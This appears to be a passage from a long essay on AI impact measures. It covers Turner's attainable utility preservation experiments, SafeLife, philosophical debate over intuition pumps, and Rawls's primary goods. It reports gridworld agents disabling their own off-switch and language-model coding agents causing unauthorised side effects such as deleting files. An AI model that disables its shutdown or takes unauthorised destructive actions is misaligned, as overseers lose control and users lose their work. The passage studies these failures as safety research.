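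The designer of an impact measure doesn't need to predict the AI's goals, because she can choose which goals the measure uses. But she still has to decide what counts as a separate state and estimate how well each goal could be achieved in a world far too large to list in a table.

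## Do experiments with randomly chosen goals bear the intuition out?

Researchers can test the intuition without knowing what goals real agents will have. A random goal is about as alien as XYZ's love of pebbles, because nobody chose it to resemble human wishes. Researchers can build an agent that tries to keep its ability to pursue several random goals, give it an unrelated job, and see what it breaks. If it avoids breaking things people care about, the intuition has some support beyond the stories and the theorems.

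Turner and various co-authors ran experiments like this between 2019 and 2022, in small computer worlds. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*.

### The penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start with a learning agent that has a task reward R. They add a list of *auxiliary goals*, which are other reward functions that the agent isn't trying to achieve. Before each action, the agent estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve each of them, and it pays for the total change:

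adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current state, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Q₁(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal 1 after action a. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, as μ does in Armstrong and Levinstein's equation.

As an invented example, suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals and could attain 8, 6 and 6 on them by doing nothing. If it shoves a crate out of its way and into a corner, it could attain only 5, 6 and 3. The total change is 6, which is 30% of the original 20, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty for shoving is 0.20. Walking round the crate changes each figure by 0.2, for a penalty of 0.02. The agent therefore walks round, even though none of its goals is about protecting crates.

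Goals have no natural common scale, so the designers choose one. In these experiments every reward lies between 0 and 1, a change of the same size counts equally for every goal, and gains count as much as losses.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. For each of 30 auxiliary goals, they assigned every state of the board a random number between 0 and 1. In most of the worlds, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square. The designers also kept a score hidden from the agent, and subtracted 2 from it if the agent caused a particular side effect.

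They compared it with an ordinary agent with no penalty and with *relative reachability*, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| World | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
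| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Correction is the world most like the asteroid story. An agent that gets switched off can't pursue any of the 30 goals, so for nearly all of them, there is a huge difference between staying on and shutting down. But the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, which in this world leads to shutdown. Disabling the switch therefore counts as high impact, and the agent accepts being turned off.

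Relative reachability counts only losses, and an agent that avoids shutdown loses nothing, so the agent disables the switch. A version of Turner's method that counted only losses failed in the same way. Changing what the agent compared the world with caused other failures. When it used the starting state, it blocked the pallet, because a moving pallet changes the board. When it used a world where it had never acted, it put the rescued vase back on the belt, as the relative reachability agent did.

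All these versions used random goals, so random goals were not enough to succeed. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability, whose auxiliary goals each reward reaching one particular state, to pass all five tests if it adopted their way of making the comparison. The table is therefore weak evidence that their goals are better than those of relative reachability. It is better evidence that a broad set of goals, none specifically about crates or people, can protect both.

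The method also needed to predict the future accurately. The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A simpler version, which looked only one step ahead, disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable it, so it seemed to lose almost nothing by waiting. For a goal that rewards staying on, the penalty was 1 instead of 250.

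### Why a handful of goals was enough

In the Options world, five random goals were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues argue that this supports the intuition, because if the ability to achieve one goal had nothing to do with the ability to achieve another, they would have had to generate an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

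The earlier example with ten outcomes suggests why so few random goals are needed. An event that removes half the outcomes removes the favourite of half of all random goals, so one random goal would miss the event half the time. The chance that five would all miss it is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The same sensitivity can stop an agent from doing its job. In these gridworlds the game ends when the agent reaches the goal square, so it can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing is therefore the largest possible, λ, which leaves the agent with 1 − λ. With λ at 0.67 it still gains 0.33, but with λ above 1 it never finishes.

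### A thousand unseen goals

The gridworld tests check for side effects that the designers picked. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested whether preserving the ability to achieve some random goals also preserves it for others, which is closer to the claim about aliens. They returned to the Options and Damage worlds and gave the agent 20 auxiliary goals. After ten steps they gave it a new goal and scored how well it had done on that goal so far and how well it could do from then on. They did the same for an ordinary agent and repeated the comparison with 1,000 random goals that neither agent had seen.

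In the Options world, the agent with the penalty scored higher on 780 of the 1,000 goals. In the Damage world it scored higher on 493, which is no better than chance, and its typical advantage was about zero. Turner and colleagues were unsure why the two worlds differed.

One possible explanation is that a random goal gives the human no special weight. It rewards whole arrangements of the board, which his pacing keeps changing, so an agent that wants one exact arrangement might do just as well, or better, with him gone. If so, bumping into him is closer to the torture on Iniron than to the asteroid.

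The agent avoided him anyway. The penalty adds up the sizes of gains and losses, so an action that helps half the goals and hurts the other half still gets a large penalty. That can't be the whole reason, though, because the agent behaved the same way under a version of the penalty that let gains and losses cancel out.

Turner and colleagues also tested a goal that rewards the agent for reaching its destination and penalises it for the side effect. The agent with the impact penalty beat the ordinary one by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. On the opposite goal, which rewards the side effect, it trailed by only 2 and 20 points. Leaving the crate alone let the designers choose either goal later, because the agent could still push the crate into the corner, whereas an agent that had already pushed it there couldn't get it out.

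### SafeLife

A gridworld has a few dozen states and one deliberately included side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test, a game in which an agent moves around a large grid that follows the rules of the Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread. It named attainable utility preservation as a method that needed further research before it could work in large, changing worlds.

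In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied the method to four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The levels also contained patterns of green cells, which did not affect the points. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

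The game has billions of states, so the agent could not learn to pursue a goal that gave each state its own random reward. Instead, it moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which was the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that goal, then 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the penalty applied.

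The main comparison was with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, called PPO, but had no penalty.

| Task | Points compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Strikingly, a method given no information about green cells reduced side effects without losing points. The size of the reduction is less certain. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the easy building levels and reused them for the other tasks, so the 28% figure may make the method look better than it is. When they ran the same settings on easy levels again in a wider comparison, the agent had just over half of PPO's side effects.

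A cruder agent received a penalty whenever cells differed from how they started, which is close to measuring impact by physical change. This agent disturbed fewer green cells than Turner's on two of the four tasks. It also scored fewer points. In the levels where new cells appeared at random, it usually scored nothing, because the world kept changing whatever the agent did.

### Was the SafeLife goal alien?

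The number from the neural network isn't a human value, but it isn't arbitrary either, since the network learned which features distinguish one scene from another. Turner and colleagues also tried an auxiliary goal closer to the random ones in the gridworlds, using a random formula instead of the learned network to turn a shrunken picture of the game into a single number. This more alien goal gave weaker results, cutting side effects by 48% in the levels where new cells appeared but only slightly on the other three tasks.

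In the gridworlds, using more random goals led to fewer side effects, as one would expect if each goal added evidence about impact. In SafeLife, one goal worked well and more than two worked poorly, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspected that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are so closely correlated that one goal is often enough, but this doesn't explain why extra goals would do harm. Goals based on more detailed summaries of the scene were harder for the agent to learn, so poor estimates of its ability to achieve them may be part of the explanation.

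The penalty may also have helped for reasons unrelated to alien values. The agent learned faster with the penalty than PPO did without it, and Turner and colleagues wondered whether the penalty gave it an extra hint about how to play. Raising the penalty's weight to five times the usual level made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. Side effects tended to increase as the agent trained on more levels.

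### What the designers had already decided

*Attainable Utility Preservation*, in *Reframing Impact*, says that Turner's intuitions about power and attainable utility predict and explain these results. The results do fit those intuitions, but several of the designers' choices helped.

The designers chose what each state records. In the gridworlds, a state records where the crate is, so a goal that gives every state a random number automatically depends on the crate's position. If the crate contained somebody's letters and the state didn't record whether they were torn, no random goal could penalize tearing them. The designers also chose side effects that mostly removed options, such as jamming a crate in a corner, whereas a cruel remark to the pacing human would leave every square reachable.

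The agent measured only its own abilities. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that the options they protect are the agent's own. Suppose a robot changes the lock on a house and keeps the only key. It can still go in and out, so its attainable utilities barely change, but the owner can't get into her home. In the asteroid story, the human and XYZ lose their abilities together, and the experiments mostly used side effects of that kind.

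The designers also needed a safe way to do nothing. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car approaching a bend, which would crash if it did nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses how hard it is in practice to choose the baseline, the measure of change and the strength of the penalty, and points to more fundamental problems that existing methods don't address.

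### Have later researchers repeated the test?

Later researchers seem to have borrowed the penalty more often than they have retested it with random goals. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing, as Turner's method does, but penalises only losses. This suits its purpose of avoiding harm, though in the gridworlds the agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch.

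Two recent tests of side effects in language-model agents start from what the user asked for or allowed, not from random goals. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but does damage along the way, such as deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found unauthorised side effects in 12.8% of the runs in which the agent achieved its goal.

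Attempts to prevent such damage also rely on human choices. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for breaking stated rules, such as reading something before changing it, and reports violation rates close to zero on small test tasks. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the random goals with evaluators that designers select. Even if these methods work well, that wouldn't show that agents with alien values agree with us about impact.

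To test that with an office assistant, researchers would have to give it auxiliary goals unrelated to the user's wishes and check which mistakes the penalty prevented. The penalty would probably apply to deleting a shared folder, because many different tasks might need the files. It might not apply to forwarding a private message to the wrong colleague, because the assistant could still do almost everything it could do before.

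## How much can imagined aliens tell us, and does their agreement make impact objective?

The agents in the gridworlds and in SafeLife were simple programs, and nobody can run an experiment on XYZ. For a robot that has beliefs and a body and values pebbles, the evidence is still stories and readers' reactions to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such stories *intuition pumps* and gave advice about when to trust them.

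### Turning the knobs

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980, in a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook without understanding them. An intuition pump is a short story designed to make people feel strongly that something must be so. Dennett wrote at the time that it usually helps you persuade others of what you think you have already seen, but doesn't help you discover anything. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a forum post that follows the idea through his work, points out that by 2013 he was also recommending intuition pumps as tools for thinking. In *Intuition Pumps*, he counts Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon among them, and says that all the great and influential work in philosophy has been "technically full of holes" but unforgettable.

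Dennett's main advice, which he credits to Douglas Hofstadter, is to "turn all the knobs", which means changing the details of a story one at a time and checking whether the intuition remains. If changing a detail that looks irrelevant makes the intuition disappear, that detail was probably producing it. Hofstadter and Dennett found five such details in Searle's Chinese Room story, including the size of the system and the speed at which the man works.

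Turner varies some details of the thought experiment himself. When he moves XYZ from Earth to Pebblia, the verdict on the asteroid changes, as it should under his explanation. Swapping the pebbles for stamps would rightly leave the verdict unchanged. The more worrying details are missing from the stories. If XYZ wants pebble collections to exist but doesn't care who owns them, or if it has saved a copy of itself on the Moon, the asteroid may not be a big deal for it. A reader looking at the cartoon robot probably makes assumptions about both without noticing.

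The wording of a thought experiment can matter too. Hofstadter wrote "a few slips" of paper where Searle had written "bits", and Searle protested that this completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett thought that if such a small change could decide whether a thought experiment works, people should know about it. Turner writes in his captions that XYZ "morally values" pebbles and that its universe feels dead. If he had described a machine whose program steers it towards piles of pebbles, readers would probably feel much less pity, although the machine would lose exactly as much and have the same reason to get out of the asteroid's way.

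Dennett also held that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and he dismissed questions such as whether a cow could give birth to a shark. XYZ meets this standard fairly well, since no law of physics prevents engineers from building a robot that collects pebbles. Pebbles don't turn into obsidian overnight, but XYZ could lose them just as completely to a flood or thieves, so the example doesn't depend on the magic.

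He also distrusted intuitions that lead nowhere, however strong they are. Turner's intuitions led him to theorems and experiments, which counts in their favour. But it also means much of the evidence now comes from those theorems and experiments, and the stories mainly explain the idea.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, asked Turner why he had started with the stories. Filan would have started with situations in which an AI system might have an undesirably high impact and looked for what they have in common, leaving aside what the English word "impact" means. Turner answered that he chose the stories mostly as a way to present the idea. He would have done it differently if people's intuitions about impact had been misleading, but he found them surprisingly clear. He added that people who argue over test cases often have different problems in mind without realising it. That can happen,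 but Filan's method has an advantage because designers have practical reasons for wanting an AI not to disable its off-switch, so they can agree on the right answer to that test. Two readers who disagree about whether a distant event feels impactful have only their feelings to go on.

### Twenty readers and their objections

If one person in ten saw the stories differently from Turner, a random sample of 20 people would have about a 12% chance of including no such person. His 20 or so early readers were not a random sample. He remarked that some people have no mental imagery, which nobody would have guessed, and that minds might differ similarly about impact. The comments under his posts suggest that people do see impact differently.

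The reader who brought up the taxi driver thought Turner had left out a kind of impact. He accepted that impact concerns *how* people can get what they want, but objected that "how *well*" turns it into a number that can only go up or down. He contrasted two idioms, "fuck my life" and "this is my life now". The second describes a change that needn't be for the better or the worse, like moving to a new city that suits you as well as the old one. Turner agreed that one could study how much people's plans change, but said he was studying something else. So part of this disagreement is about which of two things to call "impact".

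The same reader found the doomed sun "a bit fantastical" for his intuitions. He said he would have grown up with the prediction, so he couldn't imagine what he and his family would have expected. He added that people who learn that the solar system won't last forever don't usually decide that their lives have been pointless. His difficulty fits Dennett's rule about departures from reality, because he couldn't say what he would feel in a life so unlike his own.

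He also objected to a puzzle in which Turner asks readers to imagine that their only wish is to reach a grey tile in a maze, and then that they get stuck. The reader said that being stuck didn't feel especially bad, and that he wouldn't be upset unless he had expected to reach the tile. Turner called this a fair criticism. The rules of the maze made the tile reachable at first, but he had left them out because there were so many. Without that detail, the reader didn't have the intended intuition. Turner's own account says that people judge an event against what they expected, so the objection supports the account more than it harms it.

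The reader who raised the example of the distant planet, where joy and suffering exactly cancel out, suggested that his own feeling of impact was a rough guide to how much an event affects our values and our ability to achieve them, and that a contrived case can trigger it by mistake. This would protect Turner's definition, because the planet's destruction would only seem to be a big deal. But if the feeling can mislead readers about the planet, they can't be sure it is accurate about XYZ.

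Turner told this reader that he had tried to pick out a particular feeling by giving examples of it. He said that people who went by their own understanding of the feeling could probably find exceptions, and that he might not be able to clear these up without access to their emotions. That is frank, but it means it is always possible that a reader who disagrees had a different feeling in mind, so it is hard to see what reaction would be evidence against his view.

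### What happens when researchers ask more people

Experimental philosophers put thought experiments to large numbers of people and compare the answers. Edouard Machery and colleagues found in 2004 that students in Hong Kong and the United States tended to disagree about whom a name refers to in a story by the philosopher Saul Kripke. But in a later study, people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States mostly agreed about whether someone who is right about something by luck knows it.

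Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, cite Machery's conclusion that speakers of a language are unlikely to all share the same intuitions. They add that trained philosophers' intuitions may be no more reliable, because it is hard to say who counts as an expert or how to check an expert's answer. The same doubt applies to the intuitions of people who have spent years thinking about AI safety. On Williams and Barwich's reading, Dennett treats people's intuitions as a starting point that they should revise in light of scientific findings.

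These results raise more doubt about the sun and planet cases, where a handful of readers already gave different answers, than about the asteroid. The asteroid is a far simpler case than Kripke's, and the results don't show that people would disagree about it.

### An alien, or a human with one goal replaced?

Turner asks readers to judge events from XYZ's position, but they can only do so with a human mind. The XYZ they imagine looks ahead, notices losses, despairs, and has one body and one life. Turner has changed what XYZ wants but left it otherwise much like a person.

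What humans call "wanting" may itself combine several separable things. In the comments, Turner discussed a University of Michigan study in which researchers found separate brain circuits for wanting and liking in rats, and could disable either one. Rats without "liking" ate as much of a favourite food as ever but stopped licking their lips, while rats without "wanting" seemed to enjoy the food but made little effort to get it. Turner said that losing his own "liking" would be terrible, but not the worst thing that could happen, because he also cares about the world. Losing his "wanting" would be more like losing the ability to plan, because his future actions would no longer push the world towards outcomes he prefers.

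A person who is hungry usually wants food, likes it, and goes and gets it. An engineer could build an agent that does one of these without the others, and it isn't clear what would count as a big deal for such an agent. XYZ doesn't raise this problem because its feelings about pebbles fit together the way ours do about the things we love.

Fear of death raises a similar doubt. Kaj Sotala, another reader, argued that people come to value for their own sake things that at first only brought them rewards. For example, a child whose parents praise her for sharing her toys will eventually want to share them even without praise. People fear death itself as well as the ruin of their plans. So a reader who pictures XYZ beneath the asteroid might be attributing a human fear to XYZ.

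The argument that a dead robot collects no pebbles doesn't depend on fear. If XYZ has a recent copy of itself on the Moon, a reader may still feel that the robot on Earth is facing a catastrophe, even though the copy could keep collecting pebbles. When feelings and reasoning give different answers, the reasoning is the better guide to what an alien would consider high impact.

A story about one robot is weak support for a claim about almost all agents, but it can refute a claim about all agents by providing a counterexample.

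### Stars that nobody can reach

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (2019, posting as TurnTrout) uses imagined cases to argue against the view that impact is a matter of how much the world changes. He says people assumed this because it seemed so obvious. They might measure change by how far particles move, or by how many objects become different objects, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. Turner himself held the second version in early 2018. He gave himself three minutes to think of events that it gets wrong and came up with ten, including losing your keys, failing a vital exam, being locked in a room and taking a pill that makes you think murder is acceptable. No important object becomes a different object in any of them.

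Turner also describes the opposite case, in which something jumbles up many stars that nobody on Earth could ever reach. This would hugely change the state of the universe, but it wouldn't matter to us. He concludes that "how different is the world?" and "how big a deal is this?" are separate questions, and that impact happens to agents and not to the world itself. He grants that something has to be physically different for people to feel an impact, but most differences don't matter to them.

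Someone who measures impact by physical change could try to count only changes within reach. But what is within reach depends on the agent, so the definition would again refer to an agent. Turner responds similarly to the suggestion that we measure our ability to reach different states of the world, weighted by how much we care about each one. He calls this his own theory "with extra steps".

Another reader, Ricardo Meneghin, doubted that the stars would count as a huge change. Only an infinitely powerful computer could compare two complete descriptions of the universe, so real agents use simplified pictures of the world, and a useful agent's picture ignores the air it displaces when it moves. An AI that considered humans important enough to kill would have to give them a lot of weight in its picture, so designers could measure impact by measuring changes in the picture, without building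 a separate measure. But the picture would emphasise whatever bears on the AI's own goal. XYZ's picture would be mostly pebbles, and people would appear in it only as possible thieves or helpers.

Turner's other argument concerns what he calls an ontological crisis, in which a person's basic picture of reality breaks down. His cartoon shows a man reading a physics textbook and deciding that love can't exist because there are only particles. If people judged impact by measuring changes in a fixed list of things, such a crisis wouldn't affect their judgement. If they judge it by how well they can get what they want, they should become very unsure about impact, since they no longer know whether there is anything to want. Turner had been through a crisis like this two years earlier, and he remembered not knowing what was a big deal until it ended. This is one person's memory, interpreted after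 he had formed his theory, so it adds little to the examples of the stars and the locked room.

### A definition or a discovery?

Turner had granted that his explanation is a tautology, but said that earlier writers on impact had mostly ignored it. As an example, he cited a blog post about relative reachability, which defined a side effect as a disruption of the agent's *environment* that its task doesn't require. By that definition, a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying boxes causes a side effect, but one that breaks eggs to make an omelette doesn't. Turner would say that the broken vase matters because its owner can't easily repair it.

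However, Turner also wrote that his theory is descriptive and explains why people find things impactful, which a tautology can't do. If he is defining a word, the taxi driver isn't a counterexample, but his 20 readers confirmed nothing, because a definition doesn't need confirming. If he is describing what people feel, his prediction that a $20,000 bonus feels the same to someone who has no idea what things are made of could be false. But then the readers who felt an impact in the taxi example or on hearing about the planet are evidence against his theory.

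Neither reading undermines the claim about aliens, because whether one asteroid can ruin the prospects of agents as different as a robot, a novelist and a trout still depends on the world.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Turner called the asteroid's effect *objective* impact, but people use the word in several ways:

- *Independent of any agent.* A fact can be objective because it would hold if nobody wanted anything. The mass of the Earth is like this.
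- *Shared by most agents.* A judgement can be objective because agents with very different goals would all make it. Turner uses the word in this sense.
- *Fixed by an agent's situation.* Once we know what an agent wants, where it is and what it can do, there may be a right answer to how much an event matters to it, whatever anyone else thinks.

Poisons show that a property can depend on who is affected without being a matter of opinion. Chocolate poisons dogs but not people, and cyanide poisons nearly every animal. Neither would be a poison in a universe without living bodies, so even cyanide's being poisonous depends on bodies. But whether a given bar of chocolate would make a given dog ill is not a matter of opinion. The obsidian is like the chocolate because it matters only to some agents, and the asteroid is like the cyanide because it matters to nearly all of them.

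The table compares four events.

| Event | Physical change | Most agents in that place | One particular agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid hits the Earth | Large | Lose nearly everything | XYZ on Earth loses nearly everything |
| Pebbles turn into obsidian | Large | Lose little | XYZ loses everything |
| Unreachable stars change places | Enormous | Lose nothing | A being that loved the old pattern loses a great deal |
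| Somebody bolts the door of an occupied room | Tiny | Lose most of what they could do | A hermit who meant to stay in, and has food, loses little |

The amount of physical change in each row doesn't depend on any agent, but it doesn't predict what any agent stands to lose. The cases therefore count against impact being objective in this first sense.

The imagined aliens support the claim that an agent's situation determines impact, but that holds for the obsidian as much as for the asteroid. Turner calls impact "subjectively objective" in this sense, as probability is. Suppose a friend draws a card from a full pack. If you know nothing about the card, you should say the chance that it is the ace of spades is 1 in 52. Someone who has glimpsed that it is a spade should say 1 in 13. The answers differ because the two people know different things, but either person could still get the answer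 wrong given what they know.

The cases only partly support the claim that most agents would share the judgement. XYZ on Earth agrees about the asteroid, but XYZ on Pebblia doesn't, and agents with copies elsewhere or impartial goals might not either. Even if every agent agreed, impact would still depend on agents, just as cyanide would still be a poison only in relation to living things if it killed all of them. The word "objective" makes it easy to confuse universal agreement with independence from agents.

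It is also unclear which facts determine the impact on an agent. John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, pointed out that agents care about things in their own picture of the world, some of which may not exist. For example, a person who believes in ghosts may sincerely want them to be happy. If impact depends on how well she *thinks* she can achieve this, anybody who persuades her that the ghosts are miserable has a large impact on her. If it depends on how well she *really* can, the question seems to have no answer, because there are no ghosts to make happy. XYZ avoids the problem because pebbles are real, and so does anyone whose goals concern real things. But a theory that covers every possible agent would have to explain what impact means for agents who care about things that don't exist.

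### Goods that everyone is supposed to want

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether some things are worth having whatever one's goals are. The best-known list is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised (Rawls 1999). Rawls asks which basic rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their talents, their place in society and their own goals. These people don't know whether they will be monks or merchants, so they need to know what would be useful to both. Rawls calls such things *primary goods*, which a rational man wants "whatever else he wants". The social ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and he adds a sense of one's own worth.

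Rawls wanted the list because nobody has an agreed way to compare how happy two people's lives make them, or how worthwhile their goals are. People might instead agree to compare what each of them has, counting only things that they all normally need to carry out their plans. Rawls thought this would give reasonable people an "objective and common measure". A designer who can't compare XYZ's loss with a novelist's might likewise measure the loss of things that both of them need. She would still have to decide how much each thing counts. Rawls had to do the same for his own list, and he admitted that he couldn't avoid relying on intuitive estimates.

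Rawls describes a man much like the Pebblehoarder, whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, and who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls says we would be surprised to meet him and would look for some other explanation, such as a fear of other people. But if this really is his nature and nobody can change it, Rawls concludes that counting grass is what is good for him. The man needs an income and the freedom to walk in the park, so he wants some of the primary goods. It is less obvious that he would want *more* of them once he has enough to eat and can get to a lawn.

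In 1973 Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz argued that Rawls's list of primary goods isn't neutral between people's goals. Nagel objected that wealth and personal liberty suit people who each pursue a plan of their own, and are less useful to somebody whose idea of a good life depends on a whole community that shares it. Schwartz gave the example of a socialist who believes that wealth beyond a certain level would make his life worse. *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* goes further. It argues that Rawls's agreement gives acceptable results only if the primary goods are neutral, that they are not, and that the problem lies in the idea of basing justice on such an agreement.

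Rawls replied to the socialist that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. That works for a cheque, which the socialist can tear up, but it works less well if he objects to living in a rich and acquisitive society, since he can't decline that on his own.

In his 1990 preface to the revised edition, Rawls called his original account of primary goods a serious weakness because it left unclear whether the list followed from human psychology alone or also from a moral ideal of the person. He now made the list depend on that ideal, defining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who have a sense of justice and can form and revise their own idea of a good life. This made the list easier to defend among citizens of a democracy, but it was no longer simply a list of what anyone would want whatever else they wanted. The new argument doesn't apply to XYZ, which has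 no sense of justice and never revises its idea of a good life.

Schwartz's example is also a problem for Turner, who counts extra cash as objective impact because people can use it for many things. Schwartz's socialist is human and lives near shops that take cash, but might not be pleased to become rich, so even humans can disagree about money.

Agents with different values would agree more readily about the asteroid than about Rawls's primary goods. Nagel's believer in community, Schwartz's socialist and the man counting grass would all lose nearly everything they care about, because the asteroid takes away all their means. Rawls, by contrast, has to say whether a little more income makes a person better off. An impact measure that graded smaller events, such as a pay rise or a change in the law, would face the same objections as the list of primary goods. Like Turner, Rawls also keeps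 bodies fixed, since he assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities are within the normal range.

Rawls avoided using his principles of justice to draw up his list of primary goods, because he wanted to derive the principles partly from that list and the argument would have been circular. A designer who picks agents to judge impact has to avoid the same circularity, since dropping every agent whose verdicts strike her as silly would guarantee agreement.

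## Would a measure that aliens accept protect what humans care about?

Suppose a designer finds a measure of impact that humans, XYZ and nearly every other agent accept, and builds an AI that keeps its effects small by that measure. The torture on Iniron tests whether this would protect what humans care about, because it horrifies people on Earth but has almost no objective impact on them. If an AI had arranged the torture and the designer had measured impact only from Earth, the penalty would have been close to zero.

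The designer could detect this harm by measuring the impact on the prisoners instead. But suppose an AI puts a woman through an hour of agony, wipes her memory of it, and leaves her healthy, free and no poorer. She has lost only an hour she could have spent pursuing her goals, and she would have lost the same under anaesthetic. A measure based only on people's ability to pursue their goals would score the two hours the same, whoever the designer applies it to.

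### Tied shoes and lost games of Go

Turner replies in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that the worst things that could happen to humans are mostly not like this. He calls an event a *catastrophe* for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An *objective catastrophe* destroys that ability for many agents, as an asteroid strike would.

Turner grants that anything could be a catastrophe for some agent. One agent might find value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, and another might lose all possible value the moment humans lose one game of Go to an AI. He thinks human goals are much harder to ruin. People who still have energy, resources, time, helpers and competence can go on to build a better future. Much of what they care about adds up across places and times, so a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from improving things in another.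 The main thing that could ruin their whole future is therefore losing these means, which would also ruin the plans of other agents.

One reader offered a further reason to agree. To show how much goes wrong if one value is missing, Yudkowsky had imagined a mind with almost all human values except a dislike of boredom, which would replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. The reader pointed out that an agent stuck in such a loop also does nothing to guard against disasters, so boredom may be one of the ways evolution kept people capable. If many human values began like this, protecting people's abilities would protect more of what they care about than it seems to. But this would explain only where the values came from. People now want variety for its own sake, and a person who relived the same day forever would lack it even if a machine kept them safe, fed and able to leave.

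Turner also considers an event so traumatic that no human can get what she wants any more, while trout and AI systems are unaffected. This looks like a catastrophe for humans alone. He argues that it shows the fragility of human minds rather than human goals, because traumatised people would also be worse at building red cubes and at surviving.

The answer works, but it changes what he is counting. His definition counts agents, and the trauma harms only one kind of agent. To call it an objective catastrophe, he has to count the goals that someone with a human mind could pursue. "Most human catastrophes are objective" then means that whatever ruins the human future would do so for nearly any goal a human might have. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a non-human agent, such as a robot living nearby, would be any worse off.

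### Shah's three options

Turner had already defended a version of this claim in 2018, in the discussion under his list of requirements. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wanted to add a requirement that the measure alone should rule out every scenario in which humans go extinct, while still letting AI systems do most of what people use them for today. Shah doubted that any value-neutral measure could meet even this weak requirement.

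Shah's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. If humans had valued their superiority at games highly enough, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that contains no information about human values must give AlphaGo the same score either way. A low score would permit the catastrophe if people did care that much, and a high score would forbid a harmless program if they didn't. Shah concluded that either impact depends on values, or a measure of it will fail to prevent some catastrophe, or it will stop the AI from doing anything useful. The penalty of 2 for everything except doing nothing, which helped persuade Turner to drop his list, is an example of the last problem.

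Turner replied that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and still leave them able to defeat it, for example by switching it off. He thought a defeat would be a catastrophe only if it permanently destroyed something, and that human goals are not like this. He asked critics for a terrible scenario with low objective impact, and said he had not yet seen one, though one might exist.

Shah's argument seems right as a claim about every possible set of values. No measure could be safe for humans, the people who would die of shame over Go, and the agent that hates tied shoes, while still allowing anybody to do anything. But Turner needs only one general fact about humans, that they can recover from most things if they keep their abilities. The designer has to be right about this fact, but the AI doesn't have to know it, and nobody has to describe human values in detail. The way his measure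 works is therefore value-neutral, but its safety depends on a broad assumption about people.

Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability with colleagues, largely agreed with Shah on AXRP in 2021. She thought a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool as it passes. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people might if it is special, and the robot needs to know something about their preferences to tell the difference. Krakovna wasn't sure how much she liked the example. Because the loss is small in either case, it hardly counts against Turner's claim about catastrophes, but it does count against using a neutral measure to prevent ordinary damage.

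Krakovna also doubted that neutrality matters much. Designers could build human preferences into the features of the world that a measure tracks, or into the weight it gives to each option. She conceded that this might be no easier than teaching the AI human values outright. She saw an advantage in keeping the low-impact part of the reward separate, because people could inspect it for mistakes. Turner's objection to a backup built from learned values would still apply.

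### Suffering that leaves abilities intact

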